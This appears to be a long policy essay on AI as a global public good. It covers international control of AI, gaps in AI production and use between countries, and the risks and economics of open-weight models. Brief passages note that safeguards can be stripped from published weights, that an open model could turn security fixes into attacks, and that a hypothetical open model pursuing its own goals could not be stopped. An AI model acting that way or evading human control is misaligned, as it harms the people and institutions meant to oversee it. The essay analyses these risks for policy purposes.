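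The British text also leaves open who controls AI. In the original wording of the first guardrail, AI "does what we want", and "we" could be the user, the developer, the government or humanity. Burnham gave a partial answer when he said that "elected governments serving the public" must shape AI's future. Xi would find it hard to endorse that statement because China's leaders do not face competitive elections. Western governments tend to avoid Xi's phrase "humanity's common values".

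The disagreement extends to enforcement. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House planned to press G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. That would leave the Manchester Compact's independent checks to national institutes. Even Britain's institute relies on developers' goodwill because it cannot compel them to share their models, as *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out. The government could change that by law, but *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that it is putting international agreement first, which means asking other countries to accept checks that Britain cannot yet impose at home.

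The best reply to the sceptic is that losing control of AI is a different problem from competing for it. In the hospital's table, the parties have different powers, and one party's gain is often another's loss. If people lost all control of a powerful system, every entry would be "No". No government wants that, whatever it thinks of elections or censorship. Governments may therefore be able to work together if they share only a narrow meaning of "controllable", that some human institution must always be able to stop the system.

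Sheehan gives a precedent from the Cold War, when the United States shared technology with the Soviet Union to prevent accidental nuclear explosions. The two sides disagreed about who should have power in the world, but an accidental explosion in either country would have endangered both. Sheehan wrote in 2024 that no equivalent technology existed for AI, and the British institute's warning suggests this is still true.

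The reply works better for some measures than for others. Governments can exchange warnings, incident reports and test methods without settling who should control AI, but they have to face that question if they want somebody to be able to halt a dangerous project in another country. An American official who could stop a training run in Hangzhou would have control over a Chinese company, and Beijing would object to that even if it agreed that the run was dangerous. The same goes for a Chinese official and a laboratory in San Francisco. Each government could promise to halt dangerous projects on its own territory, but the other would want proof that it had done so.

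## The gap between nations: what it is and how wide

Most governments could promise tomorrow to halt every dangerous AI project on their territory, because there are none. Their worry is more often that AI will pass them by. The third premise of the argument for AI as a global public good is that the benefits will reach everyone only if the AI divide closes. The divide has at least four parts:

1. Production: who builds the models and owns the compute behind them.
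2. Use: what share of people and firms use AI.
3. Capacity: whether a country has the electricity, internet connections, skills and local-language data to use AI well and adapt it.
4. Voice: who takes part when governments and companies make the rules.

A country can lead in using AI and lag in developing it, or the reverse. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates, Singapore, Norway and Ireland had the largest shares of people using AI in early 2026. None of the four appears in Stanford HAI's count of notable models for 2025. The United States, which tops that count, ranked 21st for use.

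### Production

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), a book-length study of AI in developing countries, projects that five American companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) will spend about $775 billion on capital investment in 2026. That is more than Argentina's economy produces in a year. Brazil has one of the larger public AI plans in the developing world, worth about $4 billion over four years by Yao's account. The five companies spend that much about every two days. Amazon's share includes warehouses, but leaving them out would hardly change these comparisons.

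Sub-Saharan Africa has 18% of the world's people and 0.6% of its data-centre capacity, according to the World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* (October 2026). Its capacity per person is a thirtieth of the world average, and only 5% of its data centres are ready for AI. Data-centre capacity is a rough measure, because it counts computers that store bank records as well as those that run AI models. It also measures only where the computers are, and their owners and users may be elsewhere. An American company might own a data centre in Nairobi and rent most of it to customers in Europe, while a Kenyan start-up rents computers in Ireland.

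Skilled people tend to move to where the computing power is. Between 2011 and 2024, India had a net loss of about 200 leading AI researchers and inventors a month, and the United States had a net gain of about as many. The World Bank takes these numbers from a private company's database, which leaves out China and uses the company's own definition of "leading". India still had about 50,000 such people in 2025, more than any other country in the data except the United States.

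Developing countries supply about half of the world's exports of products for building AI systems, but the largest exporter among them is China, followed by Mexico, Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand. Export figures also exaggerate the contribution of countries that assemble imported parts, since a server exported from Mexico counts at its full price even if most of its value is in foreign chips. Mining does even less to improve a country's position in AI. The Democratic Republic of Congo produces 52% of the world's tantalum, a metal used in the capacitors of advanced chips, but this has not given it an AI industry. Malaysia has gone further, but it spent decades testing and packaging other companies' chips before a Malaysian company launched the country's first home-grown advanced AI chip in August 2025.

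### Use

Microsoft publishes the most regular figures on AI use. It estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product (one that produces text, images or other content) during each period. It starts with anonymous activity data from its own software, then scales this up to account for each country's population, internet access and mix of devices.

| Period | Global North | Global South | Difference (points) | Ratio |
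|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| January to March 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| April to June 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The last row comes from a Chinese news report on Microsoft's September release, IT之家's *微软报告* (2026).

Microsoft concludes that the gap is widening, and in percentage points it is. The company also wrote that adoption grew more than twice as fast in the North as in the South in early 2026, which is true in percentage points, as the North gained 2.8 and the South 1.3. But the South started from a lower level, and in relative terms its use grew by 9%, compared with 11% in the North. In the following quarter, both grew by about 5%.

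This kind of disagreement comes from how the gap is calculated. Suppose that AI use rises from 10% to 20% of people in one country and from 40% to 60% in another. The ratio between them falls from 4 to 3, so the gap seems to be narrowing, but the difference grows from 30 to 40 percentage points, so it seems to be widening. The gap also seems to be widening if we compare the shares of people who don't use AI. That share falls from 90% to 80% in the first country and from 60% to 40% in the second, so the first country's share rises from 1.5 times the second's to twice.

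All three calculations are correct. The difference is a good guide to how many more people would use AI if the countries were equal, and the ratio is better for comparing speeds. A journalist or a minister can pick whichever supports their point, so it helps to ask for the original percentages.

A widening difference doesn't even show that the poorer country is failing to catch up. In this invented example, the poorer country follows exactly the same path as the richer one, two years later:

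| Year | Richer country | Poorer country | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% | 15 | 4 |
| 2 | 40% | 10% | 30 | 4 |
| 3 | 60% | 20% | 40 | 3 |
| 4 | 75% | 40% | 35 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 80% | 60% | 20 | 1.3 |

The difference nearly triples before it shrinks, although the delay stays at two years. Microsoft's figures cover only about a year, and so far they fit both a delay and a lasting divide. A lasting divide would show if growth in the South levelled off while the North was still far ahead, for example because everyone with a good internet connection already used AI.

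The sources also disagree on how many people use AI. Microsoft's latest estimate for the world is 18.8% of people aged 15 to 64, or about 1 billion. OpenAI alone claims 1.2 billion weekly users. The World Bank's *Making AI work*, a blog post from June 2026, puts the monthly total at over 3 billion. Companies' own figures include teenagers and pensioners, and a total across several products may count the same person more than once. Microsoft's estimate may miss people who use AI only on a phone. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that its data are limited for Russia, Iran and parts of China. Microsoft and OpenAI also both sell AI, so neither is a neutral source.

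The size of the gap also depends on which product is measured. According to the World Bank, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT by April 2025, compared with 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income countries. These gaps are much wider than those in Microsoft's data. One reason is that OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, where people use Chinese chatbots instead. That doesn't explain the figure for low-income countries, where the share of the whole population using ChatGPT was even lower than 0.7% because many people are offline. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) cites a figure from the UN's telecommunications agency that only 27% of people in low-income countries use the internet. If that is right, about one person in 500 in those countries was using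 ChatGPT, though the number must have risen since.

Surveys of firms avoid some of these problems because they ask people directly. About 23% of formal firms in India use some form of AI, compared with 43% in the United States. The gap is smaller for simple tools. Among firms with 5 to 19 workers, the World Bank found that about a fifth had adopted chatbots across India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand, compared with a quarter in the United States. But its survey covers only registered businesses with at least five workers, and more than half of workers in low-income and lower-middle-income countries are self-employed. The survey therefore leaves out both the market trader in Lagos who asks a chatbot about prices and the much larger number who have never tried one.

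### Capacity

Use depends on things that existed long before AI. Microsoft compares the North and South on three of them:

| | Global North | Global South |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 98.1% | 88.9% |
| Internet access | 90.1% | 65.7% |
| Basic digital skills | 70.1% | 48.2% |

More than half of the gap in AI use between North and South seems to come from a gap in internet access. In early 2026, people in the North were 1.8 times as likely to use AI. Dividing the share of people who use AI by the share who are online gives 31% for the North and 23% for the South, a ratio of only 1.3. This calculation is rough, because the internet figures cover all ages while the AI figures cover people from 15 to 64. Microsoft also uses internet access to scale up its estimates, so part of the connection comes from the method. Still, the result suggests that in many places, cheaper phone contracts might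 increase AI use more than better chatbots would.

A connection may also be too unreliable to use. According to the World Bank, 32% of schools in rural sub-Saharan Africa lacked regular electricity in 2024 and 68% lacked consistent internet access. Across the region as a whole, 89% of ten-year-olds cannot read and understand a simple text. A written chatbot would be useless to them even with a perfect connection, though a spoken one might help.

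Language is a separate obstacle. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found lower AI use in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text, even after adjusting for income and internet access. Foreign developers can sometimes remove this obstacle without any effort by the country. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 87% on a difficult knowledge test in Japanese and 85% in English, and the share of Japanese people using AI rose by a third between the first half of 2025 and March 2026. Microsoft attributes part of the rise to AI's improved Japanese. The timing is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it. Developers also have much more reason to serve 120 million rich customers in Japan than Chichewa speakers in Malawi.

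Governments, like citizens, need capacity. High-income countries have more than 500 computer security incident response teams, whereas only six low-income countries have a team that belongs to the leading international association of such teams. More than 80 countries have published a national AI strategy, but Rwanda is the only one of the 25 low-income countries to have done so. The number of strategies is a poor measure of capacity, since a government can pay a consultant to write one and then ignore it. Security teams are better evidence because they need staff.

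### Voice

There is no standard measure of a country's say over AI, and counting seats gives opposite results depending on the institution. Every country has one vote in the UN General Assembly, so by that count there is no gap. The UN's new scientific panel on AI has 40 experts from a broad range of countries. But Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) points out that the panel's preliminary report found AI governance to be mostly voluntary and mainly in the hands of companies. Malawi's vote in the General Assembly gives it no influence over how a company in San Francisco or Hangzhou trains its models. *The United Nations route and the American alternative* covers what the UN is trying to do about this.

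AI rules made in some countries also affect others. Okolo and Raji argue that the European Union's AI Act and the OECD's principles are becoming models for the world, although most African, Asian and Latin American countries had no part in writing them. A Ghanaian developer who wants customers in Germany will have to follow European law whatever Ghana's parliament decides.

Dependence on American or Chinese technology only partly explains why some countries have less power to shape AI standards. Chatham House, a London think tank, attributes the gap to this dependence, but the European Union relies heavily on American AI and still wrote the most influential AI law. Its power comes from its 450 million customers, whom companies don't want to lose. The 55 members of the African Union have far more people but much less money to spend. They agreed on a common AI strategy in 2024, but it isn't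 binding, so companies can ignore it without losing anything.

### Are countries growing apart?

António Guterres told the Shanghai conference in July 2026 that hundreds of billions of dollars were flooding into AI while many developing countries received "just a trickle", and he warned of greater gaps between North and South. The news agency IPS reported the speech in *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens* (2026).

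The World Bank expects productivity gains from AI to be more than twice as large in advanced economies as in developing ones if adoption and the mix of jobs stay as they are. Wider adoption in advanced economies accounts for about two-thirds of the difference. The rest is presumably because more people there do office work that AI can help with.

In its most optimistic scenario for the 2020s, AI raises potential growth in advanced economies from 1.2% to 3.6% a year, and in developing economies from 4.1% to 4.9%. Developing economies would still grow faster, but their lead would shrink from 2.9 points to 1.3. To see what that means, suppose the rates continued indefinitely. Without AI, developing economies would halve the ratio between rich countries' output and their own in about 25 years. With AI it would take about 56. (This ignores population growth, and nobody should expect such rates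 to last for half a century.)

In this scenario, AI makes poor countries richer than they would have been without it, but slows their catching up with rich ones. Whether that is a success depends on whether the aim is for everyone to benefit or for everyone to benefit equally. The premise about the divide concerns the first aim, and developing economies as a group would benefit here even as the productivity gap widened.

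Averages can hide losers, though. Countries such as India and the Philippines have created many jobs in call centres and back offices for foreign companies, and AI can do a growing share of that work. On one large freelance platform, jobs outsourced to developing countries fell by 39% in 2025. One platform is weak evidence about a whole industry, and the World Bank also cites studies in which AI increased outsourcing or had no measurable effect. But if the jobs do disappear, giving people in these countries better AI won't bring them back and could speed up the change.

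The opposite case is that the mix of jobs in poor countries offers some protection. The World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) reports that generative AI could automate 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries and 14.2% in high-income ones. It could make another 16.2% and 18.7%, respectively, more productive. In developing countries, AI could therefore make more than three jobs more productive for each one it automates, compared with 1.3 in rich countries. These are estimates of what AI could do to today's jobs, and neither effect will reach farmers who have no electricity.

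AI has also spread faster than earlier technologies. Steam engines took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity 40 and the internet 20. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, more than 70% of its traffic came from the United States, but within six months middle-income countries accounted for half. That was still less than their share of the world's population.

Some benefits of AI have reached countries with almost no AI industry. In Bangladesh, an AI system that reads eye images let clinics screen nearly 40% more patients a day for a complication of diabetes. Pupils in Ghana used Rori, a mathematics tutor that works by text message on basic phones, for two half-hour sessions a week over eight months. They gained nearly a full year of learning, at about $5 per pupil. In Kiribati, AI that monitors fishing boats has helped the government recover about $2 million in fines.

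Kanni Wignaraja, the UN Development Programme's director for Asia and the Pacific, says in IPS's report that cases like Kiribati's are "real wins", but within a system that the Pacific did not design. She expects AI to repeat the pattern of climate change and debt faster, although she thinks the divergence is "not yet locked in" because the rules are still being written.

Medicines show that benefits can cross borders but can take years to do so. A patient in Kisumu can benefit from a drug invented abroad with the help of AI, even if Kenya has no AI industry. But the drug combinations that made HIV a manageable disease became available in rich countries in 1996, at more than $10,000 a year, and most African patients went without them until Indian companies began selling generic versions for a few hundred dollars a year in 2001. African countries didn't have to make the drugs themselves because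 manufacturers other than the patent holders were able to supply them.

### Which gap has to close?

Every country could have free and unlimited access to the world's best model while only two could build it, change it or refuse it. The others would be unable to refuse it if their hospitals, courts and tax offices had dismissed the staff who used to do the work and no other model were available. Countries would then have equal access to AI despite an extremely wide gap in their ability to produce it.

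Most people in poor countries would probably be better off in this world than they are now. A nurse in a remote clinic could get a second opinion on every patient, and a child without a teacher would have a tutor. If access is all that matters, this world is satisfactory.

AI models can work badly in places that differ from those they were developed for. In the real world, an AI tool in Nigeria recommended far too many laboratory tests because it had learned from medical practice in rich countries. A British system for prioritising suspected COVID-19 patients did much worse on data from Vietnam, where the patients were different. A tool for screening diabetics' eyes rejected more than 20% of nurses' photographs because of the lighting in the clinics. Engineers with local data can often correct such faults at modest cost. In the imaginary world, Nigeria's health ministry could only write to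 one of the two countries and hope that it would fix the tool.

Nigeria's letter would have more effect if Nigeria had a say in how the two countries ran the model. Having a say in how a model is run can partly make up for being unable to correct it, and vice versa, since a country that can correct a model itself has less need to persuade its makers. But the countries least able to correct models also tend to have the least say in how they are run.

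Suppose the other countries gain the missing abilities one at a time. The ability to change the model would remove most of the mistakes, and it takes local data, some compute and a few good engineers. The World Bank thinks most developing countries should concentrate on adopting existing tools and adapting them to local conditions, and try to advance the frontier only later, if ever. It expects adaptation to bring the largest benefits, but its evidence consists of individual cases, not a comparison between countries that adapted AI and countries that only imported it. Yao's team, though much closer to the Chinese government, similarly argues that equipment, access to platforms and short courses are not enough, and that cooperation should build the partner's own data, skills and safety tests. The section *China's offer: the World AI Cooperation Organization and its programmes* covers how far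 China's training and aid do this.

Being able to refuse would mean keeping either enough trained staff to work without the model or a second supplier. Either option costs money every year and seems wasteful until there is a dispute. *What the public-good framing leaves out* returns to the problem of dependence.

The ability to build a frontier model would cost by far the most and, for most countries, add the least. A country that can use, correct and refuse the best model gains little from building its own, except insurance against losing its supply. As with the HIV drugs, competition among several independent producers can provide much of that insurance. Ten producers would find it harder than two to agree on terms that suit them all.

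The claim that the divide must close is therefore false for producing AI and nearly true for the capacity to use it. A trial in Kenya also suggests that access alone is not enough. Small business owners there got advice from an AI assistant on WhatsApp, but only those whose businesses were already doing well benefited, because they were better at choosing which advice to follow. People need a minimum level of capacity, not the same level everywhere. If 60% of Kenyans used AI well, a patient in Kisumu would lose nothing when the share in Norway rose from 80% to 90%.

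This reasoning works for benefits such as health and schooling, which one country can enjoy whatever the others have, but it works less well where countries compete. A garment factory in Bangladesh that improves its productivity by 10% can still lose customers if a rival abroad improves by 30%. Ministers negotiating a trade agreement may likewise care less about how good their AI is than about whether the other side's is better. In such cases a widening gap does harm even if every country is above the minimum.

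The minimum may also become harder to reach. A country's engineers need more than query access to change a model, and the easiest way to get that further access is to download the weights. The World Bank finds that the open share of notable new models has fallen steadily since 2020. A country that spends ten years training engineers could find that the best models are no longer available for them to modify.

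## Open-weight models: wide access against control

Engineers who want to correct a foreign model need its weights. A developer who publishes them supplies something close to a pure public good, because copying is nearly free. A university in Nairobi with a 100-megabit connection could download Moonshot's Kimi K3 in about 35 hours. It would then have the same weights as Moonshot, and Moonshot could never take them back. A country that fears losing its supplier will welcome this permanence, but it is a drawback if the model turns out to be dangerous.

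### What a free model costs to run

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and its published files take up 1,561 gigabytes, according to the cloud company Hyperstack. At half a byte per weight they would take up 1,400 gigabytes, so some of the weights presumably take more than that. An accelerator, the kind of chip that runs large models, may have 141 gigabytes of memory, in which case it takes twelve just to load the model.

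In practice sixteen is a more realistic number. On Moonshot AI's page for the model at Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, a user described running it on two servers with eight accelerators each. The weights filled most of the memory. The rest had room for about 309,000 *tokens* (words or pieces of words) of conversation, shared among all users, although the model is designed to read up to a million tokens at once. The user also measured how the machines coped with more requests:

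| Requests at once | Tokens produced per second | Typical time per request | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.8 | 28 seconds | $794 |
| 8 | 43.9 | 31 seconds | $304 |
| 54 | 146.9 | 60 seconds | $91 |

The last column is calculated using an assumed rent of $3 an hour per accelerator, or $48 an hour for all sixteen. Actual rents vary by supplier and contract length.

A model's weights are non-rival, since one person's use leaves no less for others, but its answers are rival because users share the limited capacity of the machines that produce them. With 54 requests at once, the machines produced nearly nine times as much text as with one, but each user typically waited twice as long.

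Moonshot charges $3 per million tokens sent to its own online service and $15 per million received, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). At the assumed rent, running the free weights costs about six times as much per token of output as buying from Moonshot, even with 54 people using the machines day and night. The rent would have to fall to about 50 cents an hour for the costs to match. This comparison somewhat overstates the cost of running the weights, since output was still rising at 54 requests and newer chips would run the model faster. But a hospital in Kisumu that needs a few hundred summaries a day would pay $420,000 a year for machines that sat idle most of the time.

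Smaller models are far cheaper. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes an open model with 375 billion weights that comes close to closed models at tasks with many steps, though it is weaker at advanced science. Stored at half a byte each, its weights would fit on two accelerators. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year. Users willing to wait can therefore get strong performance for little money. This may not hold for speakers of languages such as Hausa, in which small models have done much worse than large ones.

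Published weights also help people who never run them. Several companies can host the same model if its licence allows it, so a customer who dislikes one host's prices can move to another and keep the model. Customers of a closed model can get it only from the developer and its chosen partners.

### "Open" and "public"

In July 2026 Stinckwich and colleagues asked what an AI system would need to count as a *digital public good*. The Asian Development Bank commissioned the study from the United Nations University. A UN-backed body, the Digital Public Goods Alliance, keeps a register of such goods and tests candidates against nine requirements: relevance to the UN's development goals, an approved open licence, clear ownership, independence from closed components, documentation, a way to export data, compliance with privacy and other laws, use of open standards, and a design that does no harm.

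At the start of 2026 the register held 241 goods, most of them software. Tshilidzi Marwala, the university's rector, writes in a foreword that the Alliance has not formally recognised any AI system. According to the study's summary, "very few" AI systems meet the standard. The difference may come from a few applications that the Alliance was still reviewing.

Training data is one obstacle. Advisers to the Alliance recommended that a model should count as open only if it meets the definition of the Open Source Initiative, a standards body for software. That definition requires the weights, the code, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a similar system. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied this information. NVIDIA's page for Kimi K3 also lists the size, sources and labelling of the model's training data as undisclosed. Developers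 may withhold data to protect privacy as well as commercial secrets. A hospital that trained a model on patients' records would be wrong to publish them, so a strict rule can exclude the projects that most deserve to be called open.

The requirement to do no harm is the other obstacle. Developers of ordinary software can show roughly what their program will do, but much of the harm from AI depends on what other people build from it, which the developer often can't know.

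Marwala uses "open" to describe a system's licence and "public good" to describe who benefits from it. Economists would still call weights a public good if only twenty organisations could afford to run them, but Marwala's definition is closer to what most governments seem to want. An academic the researchers interviewed went further, saying "The public good is not the AI. The public good is the SDGs" (the Sustainable Development Goals). An interviewee from government pointed out that an AI system without Khmer would be useless to Cambodians, however open its licence.

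Stinckwich and colleagues also surveyed 37 experts, who rated possible features of an AI public good out of 5. Access without interference from third parties came first, at 4.70. "Free of charge" came last, at 4.03, though experts from countries less prepared for AI rated it significantly higher. Those who valued strict open-source licensing tended to put less weight on public benefit, which the researchers take as a sign that the two aims can conflict. The evidence is thin because the sample is small and was chosen by the researchers, and because a correlation between opinions doesn't show that openness makes a system less beneficial.

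Of the twenty interviewees, nine said AI needs a definition of its own, four said it doesn't, and seven wanted to extend the existing one. Technical developers tended to favour a new definition because a model's behaviour, unlike a program's, can't be worked out from its code. One opponent said most people don't care what kind of model they use as long as it makes their lives better.

### How far open models trail

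By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the closed frontier when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026, and 93 days behind by 3 December, because the gap grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. At release, the gap was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo. There is no clear trend in these figures toward open models steadily catching up or falling behind.

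Other measures give longer delays. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests, some with questions that nobody can look up.

| Source | What it measures | How far open models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average for January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking and computer security, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
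| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with public questions | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with private questions | 8–10 months |

The difference between the last two rows is a reason to treat the others with caution. Developers can train a model, deliberately or not, on test questions that are already on the internet, so public tests probably overstate the ability of open models. A buyer should perhaps expect an open model to be six months behind in ability, even if the headline figure is three months.

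Being half a year behind the newest model hardly matters for a mathematics tutor or a clinic's assistant, but it matters more for a software company whose foreign competitors use that model, or for a bank whose attackers use it.

### Will anyone keep publishing?

Open weights follow the best-effort rule. Everyone can use the best published model, so the world needs only one developer near the frontier to keep publishing. But every developer has a reason to hope another will bear the cost.

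Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, doubts that Chinese companies can bear the cost of releasing open-weight models for long. Her comments appear in *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection from CEIAS, a think tank in Bratislava. She argues that no one can charge a lasting premium for a model whose weights anyone can use, and that fierce competition among Chinese developers reduces whatever margin remains. Investors have sold Chinese technology shares even as the models improved.

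Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution replies in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that these companies "still make money in a number of ways", and Moonshot can go on selling subscriptions and online access. The cost of running Kimi K3 supports his point, since most customers would pay more to run it themselves than to use it online. Moonshot evidently thinks it can charge nearly full price. *The Reaction of Financial Markets* found that the company had not priced K3 as a discount substitute, and The Decoder, a technology news site, put its cost only slightly below that of its American rivals, though García Herrero says that K3 came close to frontier quality at a fraction of Western prices.

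Other hosts are a danger to Moonshot because they can run the same weights without having paid for the training. A developer can limit this through its licence. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, a newsletter item, calls K3's licence restrictive. Such terms may help to keep the company publishing its weights, but they also make the weights less of a public good.

A developer can also stop releasing weights. In November 2026 Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max but kept its weights private, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*. Teams in Uganda and Singapore built on Alibaba's earlier Qwen models, which they can keep using. Alibaba may still release the new model's weights, or those of smaller related models. Until it does, a team that wants a better model will have to find another supplier.

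In the DigiChina collection, Kendra Schaefer writes that people in the industry expect Chinese companies to publish less because training costs and the risks of releasing powerful models keep rising. She reads Xi's Shanghai speech as a sign that Beijing isn't ready to give up on open source, but she expects more testing before release and stricter rules about what companies may release. Rebecca Arcesati can't tell whether the reported plans to limit foreign access come from fear of unsafe models or of leaking know-how. A safety rule might delay a model or remove some of its abilities for everyone, whereas a rule against leaks could let Chinese companies use the best models while keeping them from foreign users.

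American companies publish open-weight models as well as Chinese ones. Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December, and Mozilla reports that Washington debated banning open models in the summer and decided against it. If every Chinese developer had stopped publishing before K3.1 Pro and K3, the best open model might now be Ergo, which is 177 days behind the frontier, instead of one that is 93 days behind. Open models would lose about three months of progress, as long as American companies kept publishing, which Amazon is no more obliged to do than Alibaba.

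### Who paid for the training?

Some American officials think Chinese developers have been giving away work that American companies paid for. *Distillation* means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

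Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report from November 2026, cites an unnamed American official who said Washington regards distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. But the report also cites two people familiar with Chinese developers, who called it one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defended it in July as a standard technique.

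Is this free-riding? A company that distils a model usually pays for the answers, like any other customer, but the price of an answer doesn't cover what the answer is worth to a competitor. Suppose an American company spends $1 billion on training a model and expects to earn the money back over two years. A rival buys $10 million worth of answers, spends another $100 million on training, and publishes a model that is nearly as good after six months. Users everywhere gain. But if the first company had foreseen this, it might have trained a cheaper model, and the rival would then have had less to learn from. (The numbers are invented.)

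The delay before an open model catches up gives the developer of a closed model a temporary advantage, somewhat as a patent does, but for months instead of twenty years. Nobody knows how short the delay can get before developers stop investing. American companies have so far continued to train larger models, which suggests that the present delay is long enough. It would also be awkward for them to complain about open models catching up, since they trained their own models on other people's writing, much of it without payment.

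For countries that rely on open models, the factual question matters more than the moral one. A successful crackdown on distillation would slow the progress of the models that a Ugandan team can download if the American official is right, but would make much less difference if the other two sources are.

### Copies that nobody can withdraw

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never withdraw them afterwards. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, produced the framework with Z.ai, which publishes the weights of its GLM models. Because Z.ai has an interest in open release, the framework's acknowledgement of the drawbacks is more credible.

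Once a model's weights are published, the developer can't see who is using the model, trace abuse or make sure that a correction reaches everyone. People with the right skills can also remove the model's safeguards. Tse and colleagues weigh these risks against large benefits for poorer countries. Local engineers can adapt a model to a language that its developer ignored, clinics can use it without an internet connection, and sensitive records can stay on site.

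The two conditions for AI as a global public good partly conflict for open-weight models. Suppose that 1,000 hospitals use a model that turns out to confuse two drugs. If they all use the developer's online service, the developer can correct the fault for everyone overnight. If each runs its own copy, the developer can only publish a new version and rely on the hospitals to install it. Perhaps 900 do so within a month, and the other 100 have no technician or never hear of the fault. Suppose instead that the overnight update causes the fault. All 1,000 online customers get it at once, while hospitals with their own copies can test the update before they install it.

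When a model's weights are published, each user controls their own copy, but nobody controls all the copies. A health ministry may well prefer this, because the hospitals that run the copies have good reason to fix them. The arrangement fails when a copy harms someone other than its user. If a criminal gang uses a copy to attack a foreign power company, only the gang and whoever rents it the machines can switch that copy off.

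In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. Countries with few security staff are probably among the slowest to install updates. They may have the most to gain from open models but also be the easiest targets for people who misuse them.

The risk added by a new open model depends on what is already available. Tse and colleagues recommend comparing the model with existing tools and closed models. By this standard, a model that only matches what anyone can already download adds little risk. The comparison is sensible for each release but can mislead over a series of them. If ten successive releases each raise some risk by 10% over the last, every one looks acceptable, but together they multiply the risk by about 2.6. Tse and colleagues acknowledge this problem and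 ask developers to review the cumulative trend.

The framework leaves out loss of control on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. An open model may be no more likely than a closed one to pursue goals of its own. But if an open model did, somebody would have to stop it on thousands of machines whose owners the developer cannot identify.

### The ways out, and what each costs

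The developer could keep the weights and sell or donate access online. It could then still correct or withdraw the model, and users would usually pay less than if they ran a large model themselves. But they would depend on both the company and its government. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, describes American policy as confusing and quick to change, and mentions brief export licences for foreign access to Anthropic's models. A clinic that relied on such a model would also need a steady connection, and its patients' records would leave the country.

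*Staged release* delays publication of the weights, which is irreversible. Z.ai first let selected security companies test GLM-5.3, then offered the model online, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Moonshot followed a similar but shorter timetable. It offered Kimi K3.1 Pro online in late October and promised the weights by 4 November (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*), so outsiders had less than two weeks to find problems. A longer wait would let them find more, but would also leave users of open models further behind. Someone also has to choose the early testers, and a developer in Beijing or San Francisco is unlikely to think first of a security team in Malawi.

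Tse and colleagues propose basing a model's release on how dangerous it is. Under their scheme, a developer publishes a low-risk model in full, limits a riskier one to vetted users or online access, and suspends the release of one that crosses a "red line". They want these limits to be stricter for open models than for closed ones, because the developer can't add protection to an open model after release. The scheme is voluntary, and developers assess the risk of their own models.

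Licences are the easiest way to combine wide access with control, but also the weakest. A "responsible AI" licence lets anyone use the weights but forbids purposes such as surveillance or disinformation. Advisers to the Digital Public Goods Alliance rejected these licences as too hard to enforce. One expert told Stinckwich and colleagues that they can create a "false sense of security", and another doubted that copyright, on which most open licences rest, even applies to weights. A hospital will obey the terms, perhaps by avoiding the model altogether, but a criminal gang will ignore them.

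The remaining option is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. Tse and colleagues consider this one of the most durable protections for open models, and cite studies in which it did not harm performance on unrelated tasks. But users can give the model the missing information themselves, and researchers don't yet know which material produces which ability.

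Kimi K3.1 Pro is the most prominent trial so far. Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data before it published the weights, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The model, which anyone can download, is still far better at hacking than its predecessor, Kimi K3, which Moonshot published in July and which scored 33%. The filter cancelled about a sixth of the 57.5-point gain that the new model would have made without it.

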